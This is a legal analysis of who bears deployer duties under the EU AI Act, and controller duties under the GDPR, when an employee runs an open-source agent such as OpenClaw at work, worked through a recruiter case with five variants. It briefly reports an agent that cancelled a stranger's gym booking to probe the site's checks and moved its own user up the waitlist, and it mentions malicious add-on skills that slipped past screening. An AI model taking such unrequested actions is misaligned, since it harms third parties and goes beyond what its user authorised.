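# Who counts as the deployer when individuals run open-source AI agents at work

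## Providers, deployers and the agents employees install themselves

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) generally divide duties between those who make an AI system and those who use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the maker is the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use. The user is the deployer, defined as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. Some US state laws also place duties on deployers, with their own definitions of the term.

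EU legislators settled on these roles before AI agents were widely used. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions through tools such as email, files, browsers and other programs. An employee can now install one on their own and connect it to work accounts without telling anyone. It may then be unclear whether the deployer is the employee or the employer, or whether any deployer can be identified under the law.

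### Why the law separates maker and user

Providers and deployers know different things. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program cannot easily find out how its maker trained it or how often it errs. The maker cannot see which customers the bank scores, or whether a loan officer looks at the file before refusing somebody. So it makes sense for the maker to test and document the program, and for the bank to follow the instructions and supervise its use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a similar logic for a longer chain, in which one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a system on it, and a deployer uses the system. The model company generally has more expertise and money, while the parties further down the chain better understand the setting in which the system is used. They also point out that vendors of ordinary software in the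 United States have at times pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when the people responsible lack practical control.

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those intended for selecting job applicants. In June 2026, the EU postponed the start of those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The bank example assumes that somebody at the bank compared products, signed a contract, received the instructions and named a person to watch over the results. The Act's definition of a deployer does not require a purchase, and it covers individuals as well as companies and public bodies. But the duties are far easier to picture when an organisation has chosen, bought and supervised the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes lawmakers can divide responsibility among clearly defined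 roles, and that this assumption becomes brittle once agents act with some autonomy. An agent that an employee installs strains the assumption further, because one person chooses, configures and supervises it, and her employer may have had no part in any of this.

Agents also make the deployer's role more important. Some risks appear only when someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The company that made the model cannot fully anticipate those risks, so some of the risk management has to happen where the agent runs.

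### How an open-source agent works on one computer

The term "AI agent" has no legal definition in the EU. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary view that agents will typically count as AI systems rather than as a separate category, so the ordinary rules apply to them. The practical difference from a chatbot is that an agent can, for example, send a rejection letter itself rather than only write one and leave a person to decide whether to send it.

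An open-source agent framework is freely licensed software that anyone can install and connect to a model and their own accounts to make a working agent. OpenClaw is the best-known example. Its core is the Gateway, a program that runs on the user's machine and links the agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Slack or Microsoft Teams, so the user can assign work by sending a message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, setup takes five minutes and requires one free piece of supporting software and access to a model.

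The framework doesn't include an AI model, so users connect one themselves. They can use an API key, a secret code that lets a program call a company's model over the internet, with usage billed to the key's owner. They can also sign in with an existing subscription or run a model on their own hardware. OpenClaw's *Works with everything* lists ways to connect to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. The quick setup reuses any AI access it finds on the computer, which on an office machine could be a subscription the employer pays for.

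The agent works in a loop. The framework sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a call to one of them, such as opening a file. The framework carries out the call and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. The material the agent reads is therefore sent to the model company's servers if the model is hosted, but can stay on the machine if the model is local.

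According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services, and, if the user has connected a channel, send messages to anyone. On the default settings for a single trusted user, it runs commands without asking for approval, which the maintainers defend as deliberate. They also warn that everyone who can message the agent shares its powers, and that most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Whoever sets up the agent is left to decide who may message it and where it may act.

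Users can extend the agent's reach further with add-ons from a public registry, ClawHub. Skills are files that teach the agent a procedure, and plugins add tools and channels. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* repeats the project's advice to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before switching them on. ClawHub introduced automated screening after several malicious campaigns, but researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked in an analysis covering February to May 2026. A legitimate add-on can also bring in another company. One Gmail skill on ClawHub connects through a service named Membrane, which holds the tokens that give access to the mailbox.

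ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists several ways an agent can get into work accounts: the user clicks through a consent screen, lets the agent use passwords saved in a browser, or pastes in an access key. An agent on the user's own computer can also use anything that computer can access, including files, notes and emails, with the user's permissions. None of these routes has to involve the employer's IT department.

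### OpenClaw's first year

OpenClaw began as a hobby project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, who published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Two weeks later, Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation.

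OpenClaw introduced that foundation in mid-2026, describing it as a US non-profit whose task is to keep the software independent and under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The foundation employs a small staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI. OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to version 2.0, and the maintainers who appear in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* include an engineer at Red Hat and the chief executive of another firm, as well as foundation staff. The people who write the code have little way of knowing who runs it, because by default an installation sends nothing back beyond a version check, which the user can turn off.

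Public interest in OpenClaw peaked in March 2026 and has since cooled substantially, according to Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026). The software began as an assistant for one person, and its earlier security guidance assumed a single user. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, lets colleagues share a session, keeps track of who asked the agent for what, and gives administrators role-based permissions and approval controls. Franzen considers it closer to something an organisation could deploy for its staff, but cautions that the stronger protections are not necessarily on by default. In November 2026 the foundation was still trying to attract companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

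Larger vendors have built products on OpenClaw's code. Microsoft's Scout, for example, is an office agent that uses OpenClaw's technology and adds Microsoft's own security controls. A firm that buys Scout is in roughly the same position as the bank, with a supplier, a contract and someone to call, but a firm whose employee downloads OpenClaw for free has none of these. The problem would remain even if OpenClaw became less popular, because other products now do much the same. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* describes the functionality as ubiquitous.

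### A recruiter and her agent

Suppose a recruiter at a 200-person firm installs OpenClaw on her work computer and connects it to a hosted model and to the mailbox that receives job applications. She tells it to read the applications, rank the candidates and send rejections to the lowest-ranked. Six parties have some connection to what the agent does.

| Party | In the recruiter's case | What they control |
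|---|---|---|
| Model company | The company whose hosted model she uses | The model's training and safeguards, and the terms of her account |
| Framework maintainers | The OpenClaw Foundation and outside contributors | The code and its default settings |
| Add-on authors | Whoever wrote the skills she downloads | The instructions and code in each skill |
| Employee | The recruiter | The choice of model, skills, accounts and task, and how closely she checks the results |
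| Employer | The firm | Her job, the mailbox and the company's rules on software |
| Affected person | A job applicant | Nothing beyond the application itself |

The applicant is the only one of the six who has no say in the set-up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a small case of the same kind, in which an OpenClaw agent using an Australian gym's booking site told its user that the site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the head of the waiting list, which moved the user up from fourth to third. The person who lost the place had no dealings with the user, the maintainers or the model company. A rejected applicant is in much the same position, and may never learn that an agent did the ranking.

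Who counts as the deployer may depend on what the firm knew and allowed, whose equipment the agent ran on, and whether the recruiter is an employee. Five variants of the case separate these facts.

- **Variant A:** the firm approved the agent.
- **Variant B:** her manager knows about the agent and says nothing.
- **Variant C:** a written company policy bans such tools, and she installs one anyway.
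- **Variant D:** the agent runs on her own laptop and her own account, but reaches work data.
- **Variant E:** she is a freelancer whom the firm pays to recruit.

Variants B and C, and D if the firm never agreed to it, are cases of unapproved use, meaning the use of an AI tool for work without the employer's permission, whether the employer has banned it, tolerates it or does not know of it. Many people call this shadow AI. In B a manager with authority over the recruiter's work knows of the agent, but it is unclear whether the manager's silence commits the firm. In C the firm has refused permission but still benefits from the faster hiring. In D the firm owns neither the computer nor the account, but the applications are in its care. The freelancer in E may run the same agent for several clients, none of whom chose it.

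The recruiter might instead use the agent only to draft routine emails, such as a reply to a supplier or a note about a meeting room. This is low-risk, and few people would want the law to treat it like rejecting job applicants. Yet the installation can be identical in both cases, with the same model and mailbox, and she can switch from one task to the other by sending the agent a message.

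## What "using a system under its authority" means in the EU AI Act

Whether the recruiter or her firm has the deployer's duties depends on the phrase "using an AI system under its authority" in Article 3(4) of the AI Act. Article 3, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines 68 terms but not "use" or "authority". The Commission has since issued non-binding guidelines explaining how it understands both words.

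### Who can be a deployer

The recruiter is a natural person and the firm is a legal person, so either could qualify as a deployer. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A freelancer in Belgrade who ranks applicants with an AI agent for a firm in Vienna could therefore be a deployer under the Act.

A firm can use a tool only through the people who work for it, so some rule has to determine when an employee's act counts as the firm's. The definition in Article 3(4) doesn't contain one. It also doesn't limit a system to a single deployer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of an operator that uses its own system and also supplies it to other deployers. It is less clear whether two parties can both be deployers of the same use, such as one round of rejections.

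### What counts as using a system

In the same guidelines, the European Commission reads "use" broadly, to cover any time after a system is placed on the market or put into service. Use can include building the system into one's own services and processes, and an agent connected to the applications mailbox fits that description. Assembling the agent may also make someone its provider, which brings heavier duties.

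A person can interact with an AI system without using it under their authority. CDBF's *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, a Swiss legal commentary, distinguishes using a system from merely enjoying its results, and limits the deployer's role to those with "a certain degree of control". It gives the example of a bank customer who questions the chatbot on the bank's website. The customer decides what to ask, but the bank controls how the chatbot responds, so the bank is probably the deployer. A job applicant who gets a message from the recruiter's agent is in the same position as the bank customer, since the recruiter set up the agent and has far more control over it.

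The firm also doesn't become a deployer merely because it benefits from the system through faster hiring. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, exclude those who receive AI-generated content "without having authority over the use of the AI system".

The definition of deployer may matter less for practices that the Act bans outright. Article 5, for example, prohibits using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 doesn't mention providers or deployers, which leaves some doubt about whom it binds. If it binds anyone who uses such a system, a recruiter whose agent inferred her colleagues' emotions from video calls would break the law even if her firm were the deployer.

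### Exceptions for personal use and open-source software

The Act excludes personal use twice. Article 3(4) leaves personal users out of the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts natural persons engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the obligations of deployers. Read literally, the two provisions are hard to reconcile, because Article 2(10) exempts people who are not deployers under Article 3(4). Only Article 2(10) includes the word "purely".

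The European Commission treats the two provisions as overlapping. It considers an activity professional if the activity regularly brings a person an economic benefit or is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance practice. A person is exempt only if they act in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional.

Ranking job applicants is the recruiter's job, so she cannot rely on the exception, even in variant D, where the agent runs on her own laptop and account. Schwartmann, Benedikt and Köhler (2025), in the German handbook *Expertenwissen KI und Datenschutz*, reach the same result by comparison with a text written for work, which does not become private when it is written on a private computer with private software. They also count polishing a work email as professional use, so the recruiter's routine correspondence is professional too, although it carries little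 risk. Planning a private trip is personal, and on this logic would stay personal even if she asked the agent to do it on the firm's computer during her lunch break.

Breaking a company rule doesn't seem to change whether use counts as personal or professional. The European Commission considers that criminal activity can never be purely personal, but that the exception for personal use still applies to other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection law. A breach of company policy is less serious than either, so it would be odd if it turned personal use into professional use, or the reverse.

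The open-source licence is unlikely to exempt the recruiter. Article 2(12) excludes open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50's transparency rules. The European Commission considers that Article 50 covers agents capable of interacting with people, including the person who instructs them. It also expects deployers of open-source systems covered by Article 50 to meet any transparency duties they have.

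Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, sometimes clarify a vague definition. The recital on deployers, on the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, mostly repeats Article 3(4). It adds only that the use of some systems may affect people other than the deployer. The rejected applicant is one such person. This is a good reason to give someone the deployer's duties, but it doesn't help identify the deployer.

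### "Authority" in English, German and French

In English, "authority" suggests power over other people. An employer has authority over its staff, so one could say that everything they do at work happens under that authority. The German version instead uses "in eigener Verantwortung" ("on one's own responsibility"), according to BDA's *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the German employers' federation. The French version also includes the word "own". CDBF, in a machine translation, quotes it as "under its own authority".

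The difference matters most in variant C, where the firm has banned such tools and the recruiter installs one anyway. A reader of the English text could still say that she used the agent under the firm's authority, since she was doing its work and was subject to its orders. A reader of the German text would more naturally say that she acted on her own responsibility, since the firm had banned the tool.

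All language versions of an EU regulation have equal legal force. Where they differ, the Court of Justice of the European Union looks at the purpose and general scheme of the rules instead of choosing one language. The German wording therefore supports treating the recruiter as the deployer, but it is not conclusive.

### How the Commission reads authority

In February 2025, the European Commission defined authority as "assuming responsibility" both for the decision to deploy a system and for how the deployer uses it in practice. This definition is closer to the German wording than to the ordinary English sense of authority.

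The European Commission repeated this definition in July 2026 and said that the manner of use includes the system's outputs. It added that authority "does not necessarily require technical control" over the system's operation, as long as the deployer decides the purposes and manner of use. It said this also applies to decentralised workflows and corporate groups.

A bank that rents a scoring service it cannot inspect is thus still a deployer. Likewise, the firm would still be the deployer of an agent it had approved, even if the agent runs on a recruiter's laptop. But if the firm never approved the agent, the same passage less clearly makes it the deployer. The firm wanted the applications sorted, but the recruiter decided to use an agent and wrote its instructions.

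The phrase "assuming responsibility" is also ambiguous. It may mean making a decision and accepting responsibility for it. In that sense, a firm that has never heard of the agent has not assumed responsibility, and a recruiter who hides the agent from her manager has not clearly done so either. The phrase may instead mean being legally responsible. The definition would then be circular, because the purpose of identifying the deployer is to know whom to hold responsible.

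### What the Commission says about employees

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission wrote that where a legal person is the deployer, employees who "act within the procedures and under the control of that person" should not count as the deployer. It changed the wording slightly in its 2026 guidelines, which state that employees who act "under the instructions and under the control" of the legal person, such as web designers, content creators and journalists, are not "separate deployers". The questions and answers on the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page follow the newer wording.

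A company remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control.

In 2025, the European Commission wrote that the Act covers people's use of AI on behalf of a professional deployer or under its authority, but did not say whose duty it was to comply. In 2026, it specified that such use falls within the professional deployer's own transparency obligations.

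These statements have limited legal weight. The Commission describes both sets of guidelines as non-binding and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 2025 guidelines cover banned practices and the 2026 guidelines cover transparency, so neither focuses on high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. But the Act has only one definition of a deployer, so the Commission's reading of "authority" should apply to those uses too.

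### The employee outside the procedures

Neither passage on staff settles the case of an employee who installs an agent without permission. In both, the Commission starts from a situation where the deployer "is a legal person under whose authority the system is used", so it takes the firm's status as given and then explains that the employees are not deployers. When the recruiter runs a banned agent, whether the firm is the deployer is in dispute.

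The rule exempts employees who follow the procedures but leaves open whether those who act outside them are deployers. The Commission may not have had the second group in mind.

It is also unclear whether the recruiter is acting outside the firm's procedures. She follows its procedure for hiring, in which someone reads the applications and rejects the weakest, but ignores its procedure for approving software. She was told to sort applications, but nobody told her to use an agent. The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. If it means the right to give orders, the firm controls her even while she disobeys, but if it means actual supervision, the firm has no control over a tool it doesn't know about.

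At least three readings of the Act are compatible with this guidance.

### The employer is always the deployer of work use

On the broadest reading, a firm is the deployer of every AI system its employees use for work, with or without permission. On this view, the firm's authority comes from its position as employer, which lets it direct how staff work and forbid particular tools, and it keeps that authority when someone disobeys. Since a firm acts only through people, the recruiter's use of the agent in her job is the firm's use.

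The European Commission's passage on people who act "on behalf or under the authority" of a professional deployer offers some support for this. The two conditions are alternatives. Even if the recruiter had no authority to install the agent, she ranks candidates on the firm's behalf, and the rejections go out in its name. The Act's protective purpose also supports this, because an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects suffers the same loss whether or not the firm has a policy on AI tools.

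There is also a practical argument for treating the firm as the deployer. In its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission says the roles should be interpreted in light of who is "best placed to adopt specific preventive and mitigating measures". The firm can block software on its computers, restrict access to the mailbox and train its staff, while the recruiter can do little beyond supervising her own agent.

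The German employers' confederation BDA already accepts a version of this reading for ordinary cases. It says employers that merely use other companies' AI applications in their business are usually deployers. In an example close to the recruiter's case, an HR department that uses Google Gemini to compare and pre-sort CVs comes under the high-risk rules. BDA advises employers to list all the AI systems in use and work out their own role for each. It doesn't discuss systems that employees haven't disclosed.

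The main difficulty with treating the firm as the deployer of all work use is the Commission's own definition. A firm that doesn't know about an agent hasn't decided to deploy it or how to use it. The firm counts as the deployer only if "assuming responsibility" is replaced with something like "being in a position to take responsibility". This reading also gives little effect to the condition that employees act within the procedures and under the control of the firm. If the firm were the deployer of all work use, the Commission could have said so without any condition.

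A defender could answer that the condition only protects employees from becoming deployers alongside the firm and doesn't affect the firm's own status. The 2026 phrase "separate deployers" fits this answer. On that view, the firm is a deployer in every variant that involves an employee, and a disobedient recruiter may be a second one. The answer is plausible, but it doesn't explain how a firm can assume responsibility for a decision it never took.

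### The employer is the deployer only if it allowed or tolerated the use

On a narrower reading, which applies the Commission's definition literally, authority requires a decision, so the firm is the deployer only if it decided to allow the agent. It can decide this expressly, by approving the agent, or tacitly, when someone with the power to stop the recruiter learns of the agent and lets her carry on.

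A provider of a general-purpose system may be unable to tell whether a customer uses it for a banned purpose. The European Commission therefore expects the provider to exclude such use in its terms and to take appropriate measures if it becomes aware of misuse. By analogy, an employer that bans unapproved agents has done what is expected of it until it finds one in use.

Lawyers disagree about whether an employer that only tolerates the use of an AI tool is a deployer. *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), by employment lawyers at the international law firm Freshfields, considers employees who use freely accessible AI tools in a browser, such as translation programs. Employers that "merely allow or tolerate" such tools may arguably lack the authority to be deployers. This may change if the tools are integral to the employees' work or the company's operations, which suggests that they are used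 under the employer's authority.

This test doesn't depend on whether the firm permits the tool. A translation website that a firm allows but hardly relies on might fall outside its authority. An agent that ranks every applicant is integral to the firm's hiring, even if the firm has banned it. Freshfields doesn't discuss banned tools and may not have meant to go that far, but a test based on importance could make an employer the deployer of a tool it had banned.

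Tying the deployer's role to knowledge also gives firms a reason not to find out which agents their staff use. A firm that surveys its staff and finds 40 agents becomes the deployer of the ones it allows, while a competitor that never asks has no duties for the same agents. A standard that included what the firm ought to have known could close this loophole, but neither Article 3(4) nor the Commission's guidelines mention one.

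Under this reading, the firm isn't the deployer in variant C, so either the recruiter is or nobody is. Having no deployer would be hard to defend. The Act exempts personal use, but the agent's work is plainly professional, so the legislators presumably wanted it to have a deployer.

### The disobedient employee is the deployer

The remaining possibility is that an employee who installs an agent against her employer's rules becomes its deployer herself. Natural persons can be deployers, and the exception for personal use doesn't apply to work. The recruiter decided to run the agent and decided how to use it, which are the two elements of authority in the Commission's definition. The Commission exempts employees who follow the firm's procedures or instructions, but she followed neither when she installed the agent.

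The German phrase "on one's own responsibility" supports this reading, as does the control test that CDBF proposes, since nobody has more control over the agent than the recruiter. Schwartmann and colleagues come close to it in their handbook, where they say that whoever uses an AI system at work operates it in the legal sense, just as whoever uses a carpenter's saw operates the saw. They also warn that an employee who defies company instructions and uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with duties that an ordinary user could hardly manage.

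However, the saw comparison would make every employee who uses AI at work a deployer, since a carpenter operates the saw even when the boss has told him to. The Commission's guidelines reject that result for employees who follow the rules. Schwartmann and colleagues apparently wrote before those guidelines appeared, since they describe the Commission's guidance on the definition of an AI system as still to come. Their argument is more useful for employees who break the rules, whom the guidelines don't exclude from being deployers.

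Under this reading, a firm could ban all AI agents in its staff handbook, never check whether anyone complies, and still benefit from the agents' work. Each time something went wrong, the ban would move the deployer's duties from the firm to a single employee with far less money and no power over the firm's systems. The applicant would then have to seek a remedy from a recruiter whose name may not appear on the rejection.

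Disobedience also may not be enough to separate her use from the firm's. The recruiter broke a rule about which tools to use, but she was still working for the firm, ranking its applicants for its vacancies. An employee who used the same agent to run a private recruitment business on the side would be acting on her own responsibility in a much fuller sense. The reading is more convincing for that employee than for someone who wanted to finish her assigned work sooner.

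### The readings applied to the recruiter

The table shows who would be the deployer in each variant.

| Variant | Employer is always the deployer | Employer only if it allowed or tolerated the agent | Disobedient employee is the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the firm approved the agent | Firm | Firm | Firm, if she stays within the approval |
| B: her manager knows and says nothing | Firm | Firm, if the manager's silence counts as the firm's | Probably the firm, since she has broken no rule |
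| C: a written policy bans such tools | Firm | Recruiter or nobody | Recruiter |
| D: her own laptop and account, with work data | Firm | Firm if it agreed or tolerated the use, otherwise recruiter or nobody | Recruiter, if she broke the firm's rules |
| E: she is a freelancer | Freelancer, unless the firm directs her use of the agent | Freelancer, unless the firm directs her use of the agent | Freelancer, unless the firm directs her use of the agent |

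Even in Variant A, the easiest case, the answer depends on what the firm approved. Suppose the firm let her use the agent to draft emails, and she later told it to rank candidates. The firm approved the agent but not this use. Since the Commission's definition of authority includes how a system is actually used, approving an installation may not be enough to make the firm responsible for everything the agent later does. A firm that approves a general-purpose agent without limits has a weaker case for denying responsibility than one that named the permitted tasks.

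In variant B, the firm's position depends on the manager's authority. If the manager may choose tools for the team, her silence looks like a decision to let the agent run. If only the IT department may approve software, she has tolerated something she had no power to allow. The Act has no rule on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The firm is probably the deployer, because the manager controls the recruiter's daily work and could have stopped her. Freshfields would presumably want to know how much the firm's hiring relied on the agent.

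The readings differ most in variant C. The Commission's definition of authority fits the recruiter better than the firm, since she made both relevant decisions and the firm had refused permission, but the passage on use "on behalf" of a professional deployer fits the firm better. An unenforced ban would weaken the firm's argument considerably. If managers know that half the team runs agents despite the policy, the firm has in practice tolerated them, and the case becomes much like variant B.

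Variant D changes the analysis little. The use isn't personal just because the recruiter owns the laptop, and under the 2026 guidelines the firm can have authority without technical control. The firm's authority again depends on whether it agreed to the use. Data protection law has its own test for who is responsible for the applicants' data.

The guidance is clearer for the freelancer in variant E. According to the European Commission, a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement from an agency "without taking decisions and exercising control over whether and how" the agency uses AI. A firm that pays a freelancer to find candidates and leaves the method to her is in the same position. The Commission also lists freelancers among those who must comply as deployers when they use AI professionally. The firm would be the deployer if it told her to use a particular agent and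 supervised her use of it, because she would then be operating the system on the firm's behalf and under its control.

The comparison with the advertising agency can also help a firm that has banned agents. Like the agency's client, the firm asked for a result and did not decide to use AI. But an employer has the right to tell its staff how to organise their work, while a client generally has no such right over an agency. The main difference between the readings is whether that right amounts to authority when the employer does not use it.

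The Commission's passages on authority and employees cite only articles of the Act, no court rulings. The commentaries by Freshfields, CDBF and Schwartmann and colleagues don't rely on a ruling for this point either. The *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the 2025 guidelines as non-binding and calls for a case-by-case assessment of banned practices. A national authority acting against a deployer will have to decide whether to target the firm or the employee, and a court hearing a challenge could then ask the Court of Justice what "authority" means.

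## How data protection law treats employees who act without permission

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has already considered data protection cases involving employees who disobeyed their employer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places most of its duties on the "controller". Courts and regulators have usually found that an organisation remains the controller when an employee breaks its rules, as long as the employee was doing the organisation's work.

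### The controller and its staff

The controller is the person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, meaning why and how the data is processed. The recruiter's firm collects applications to fill its vacancies, so it is already the controller of the applicants' data before anyone installs an agent.

Under Article 29 of the GDPR, anyone who acts under a controller's authority and has access to personal data may process that data only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Article 32(4) obliges the controller to take steps to ensure that these people comply, so the GDPR treats disobedience as a risk that the controller has to manage.

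In *Pankki S*, the CJEU (2023) held that bank employees who consult customer data under the bank's authority and on its instructions are not "recipients" of the data, so they do not count as outsiders to whom the bank has disclosed it. The case was brought by a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest, but did not give him the names. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but could obtain the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court would then have to weigh his colleagues' rights too.

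Nobody in *Pankki S* argued that the staff had ignored their instructions, but the court noted that access records can help a person check whether employees acted under the controller's authority. A rejected applicant could ask the firm for similar information, but a firm that doesn't know about the recruiter's agent would give an incomplete answer.

### Why blaming the employee is not enough

The closest ruling to variant C, in which the recruiter installs a banned agent, is the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). A German lawyer told juris, a legal database company, to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him two more leaflets, and a third after he complained, so he sued for compensation. The company argued, among other things, that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions.

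Under Article 82, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU held that an employee's disobedience does not prove this, because the controller must ensure that employees apply its instructions correctly. The controller must show that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. The court reasoned that if an employee's disobedience were enough, people would lose much of the benefit of their right to compensation.

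A firm's written ban on AI agents shows only that it gave an instruction. The firm would also need evidence of its own precautions, such as limits on who could connect software to the applications mailbox. The applicant would still have to prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. The infringement could be of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The GDPR's recitals give recruitment without human intervention as an example.

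The juris employee apparently mishandled a task, whereas the recruiter brings in a tool the firm has forbidden. The recruiter's breach is more deliberate, but the court's reasoning does not depend on how serious the disobedience is.

### Fines for what employees do

The rules on fines differ slightly because they require fault. In the case that led to the CJEU's ruling in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Berlin data protection authority had fined a property company about €14.4 million for keeping tenants' data that it may no longer have needed. A Berlin court threw out the fine, partly because German law required the authority to attribute the offence to an identified representative of the company.

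The CJEU rejected that requirement and held that companies are liable for infringements by their managers and by "any other person acting in the course of the business" and on the company's behalf. The authority need not identify the individual, and management need not have known. But the authority must establish that the controller acted intentionally or negligently. It can do so if the controller "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, even if the controller didn't realise it was breaking the GDPR.

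The law is less clear about whose negligence counts when one employee evades a rule that the company seriously tried to enforce. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch criticises the court for not requiring proof that the company was badly organised, and argues that the ruling in effect makes companies answer for all their employees' conduct. If that is right, the recruiter's carelessness could be enough to fine the company. A more lenient reading would require the authority to identify something the company itself failed to do. In either case, the authority must consider the company's precautions when it sets the amount of the fine.

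### When the employee becomes the controller

An employee can become a controller by using the organisation's data for their own ends, according to *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. German lawyers call such conduct *Mitarbeiterexzess*, or employee excess. *Unternehmen haften für Datenschutzverstöße ihrer Beschäftigten!* (2019), a resolution by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the German authorities, holds companies liable for their employees' culpable breaches except in cases of excess.

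According to *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2025), a newsletter from the German law firm Brandi, whether an employee's act counts as an excess depends objectively on whether it falls within the employee's job. A selfish motive alone does not make it an excess. For example, a recruiter who runs an agent so she can go home early is still recruiting for the firm.

Authorities have fined individual employees for data protection breaches committed for private purposes. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer €1,400 for looking up the car registration of someone he had met by chance (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2019). He used the result to find the person's mobile number and called it. The authority did not attribute the breach to the police, because the officer had acted for exclusively private purposes.

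Heuking's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart* (2025) reports that a court reached a similar result in February 2025. An officer had looked up a colleague in a police database without an official reason. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the colleague was in custody at the time. The court followed the EDPB's guidelines, held that the officer was the controller and considered a fine of €1,500 appropriate. The Berlin authority fined 23 officers in 2024 for private use of police data, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Multiple Police Officers*. These officers all misused a system that their employer had provided, whereas the recruiter uses a forbidden tool for her employer's purposes, so the doctrine of excess does not fit her.

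The Bavarian authorities take a narrower view of when an employee becomes a controller. According to Brandi, they reason that someone who searches the employer's database for private reasons has not decided how that database works. They would treat the employee as a controller only once she processes the data further with resources that don't belong to the employer. A personal laptop would count, so the rule seems relevant to variant D. But it concerns data taken for private purposes, and ranking the firm's applicants is not a private purpose.

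Even a genuine excess does not always protect the employer. Brandi considers that giving the employee access to the data can be enough to involve the company in the damage, unless it can prove that it took adequate measures such as training and supervision. If the company condones the conduct, the law may attribute it to the company.

### What data protection authorities say about agents

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned in February 2026 of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. The warning comes up in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), a set of questions from Dutch MP Zwinkels with answers from State Secretary Aerdts. Aerdts repeated the AP's call not to use OpenClaw on systems with privacy-sensitive or confidential data, such as the recruiter's mailbox. Aerdts also acknowledged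 that it can become unclear who is responsible for an assistant's actions and considered it important to clarify this, but did not say whether the employee or the employer should be responsible.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has more experience with chatbots than with agents. Computable describes a data breach at a Dutch medical practice, where an employee entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. At a telecoms company, an employee entered a file containing customers' addresses. Controllers must report such breaches to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty applies even when an employee broke the rules, and it would also apply if an agent sent applications to a model company without permission.

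The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate in their systems and processes". This clearly covers an agent that a firm has approved, but it is less clear that a firm has deployed or integrated one that an employee installed in secret. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes a broader passage, which states that people, and therefore organisations, remain responsible for data processing that an AI agent carries out. The regulator seems to assume that a human's responsibility at work is also the organisation's.

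Inside Privacy notes that the report is not formal guidance. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* describes the report's accountability section as only half a page long and lists unauthorised agents among the issues organisations still need to address.

### Whether the rulings apply to the AI Act

The words "under its authority" in the AI Act's definition of a deployer closely match wording in Article 29 of the GDPR. In the juris case, the CJEU treated an employee as acting under the controller's authority even if he had ignored its instructions. If "authority" meant the same in both laws, a firm would be the deployer of an agent that an employee ran at work, even if the firm had banned it.

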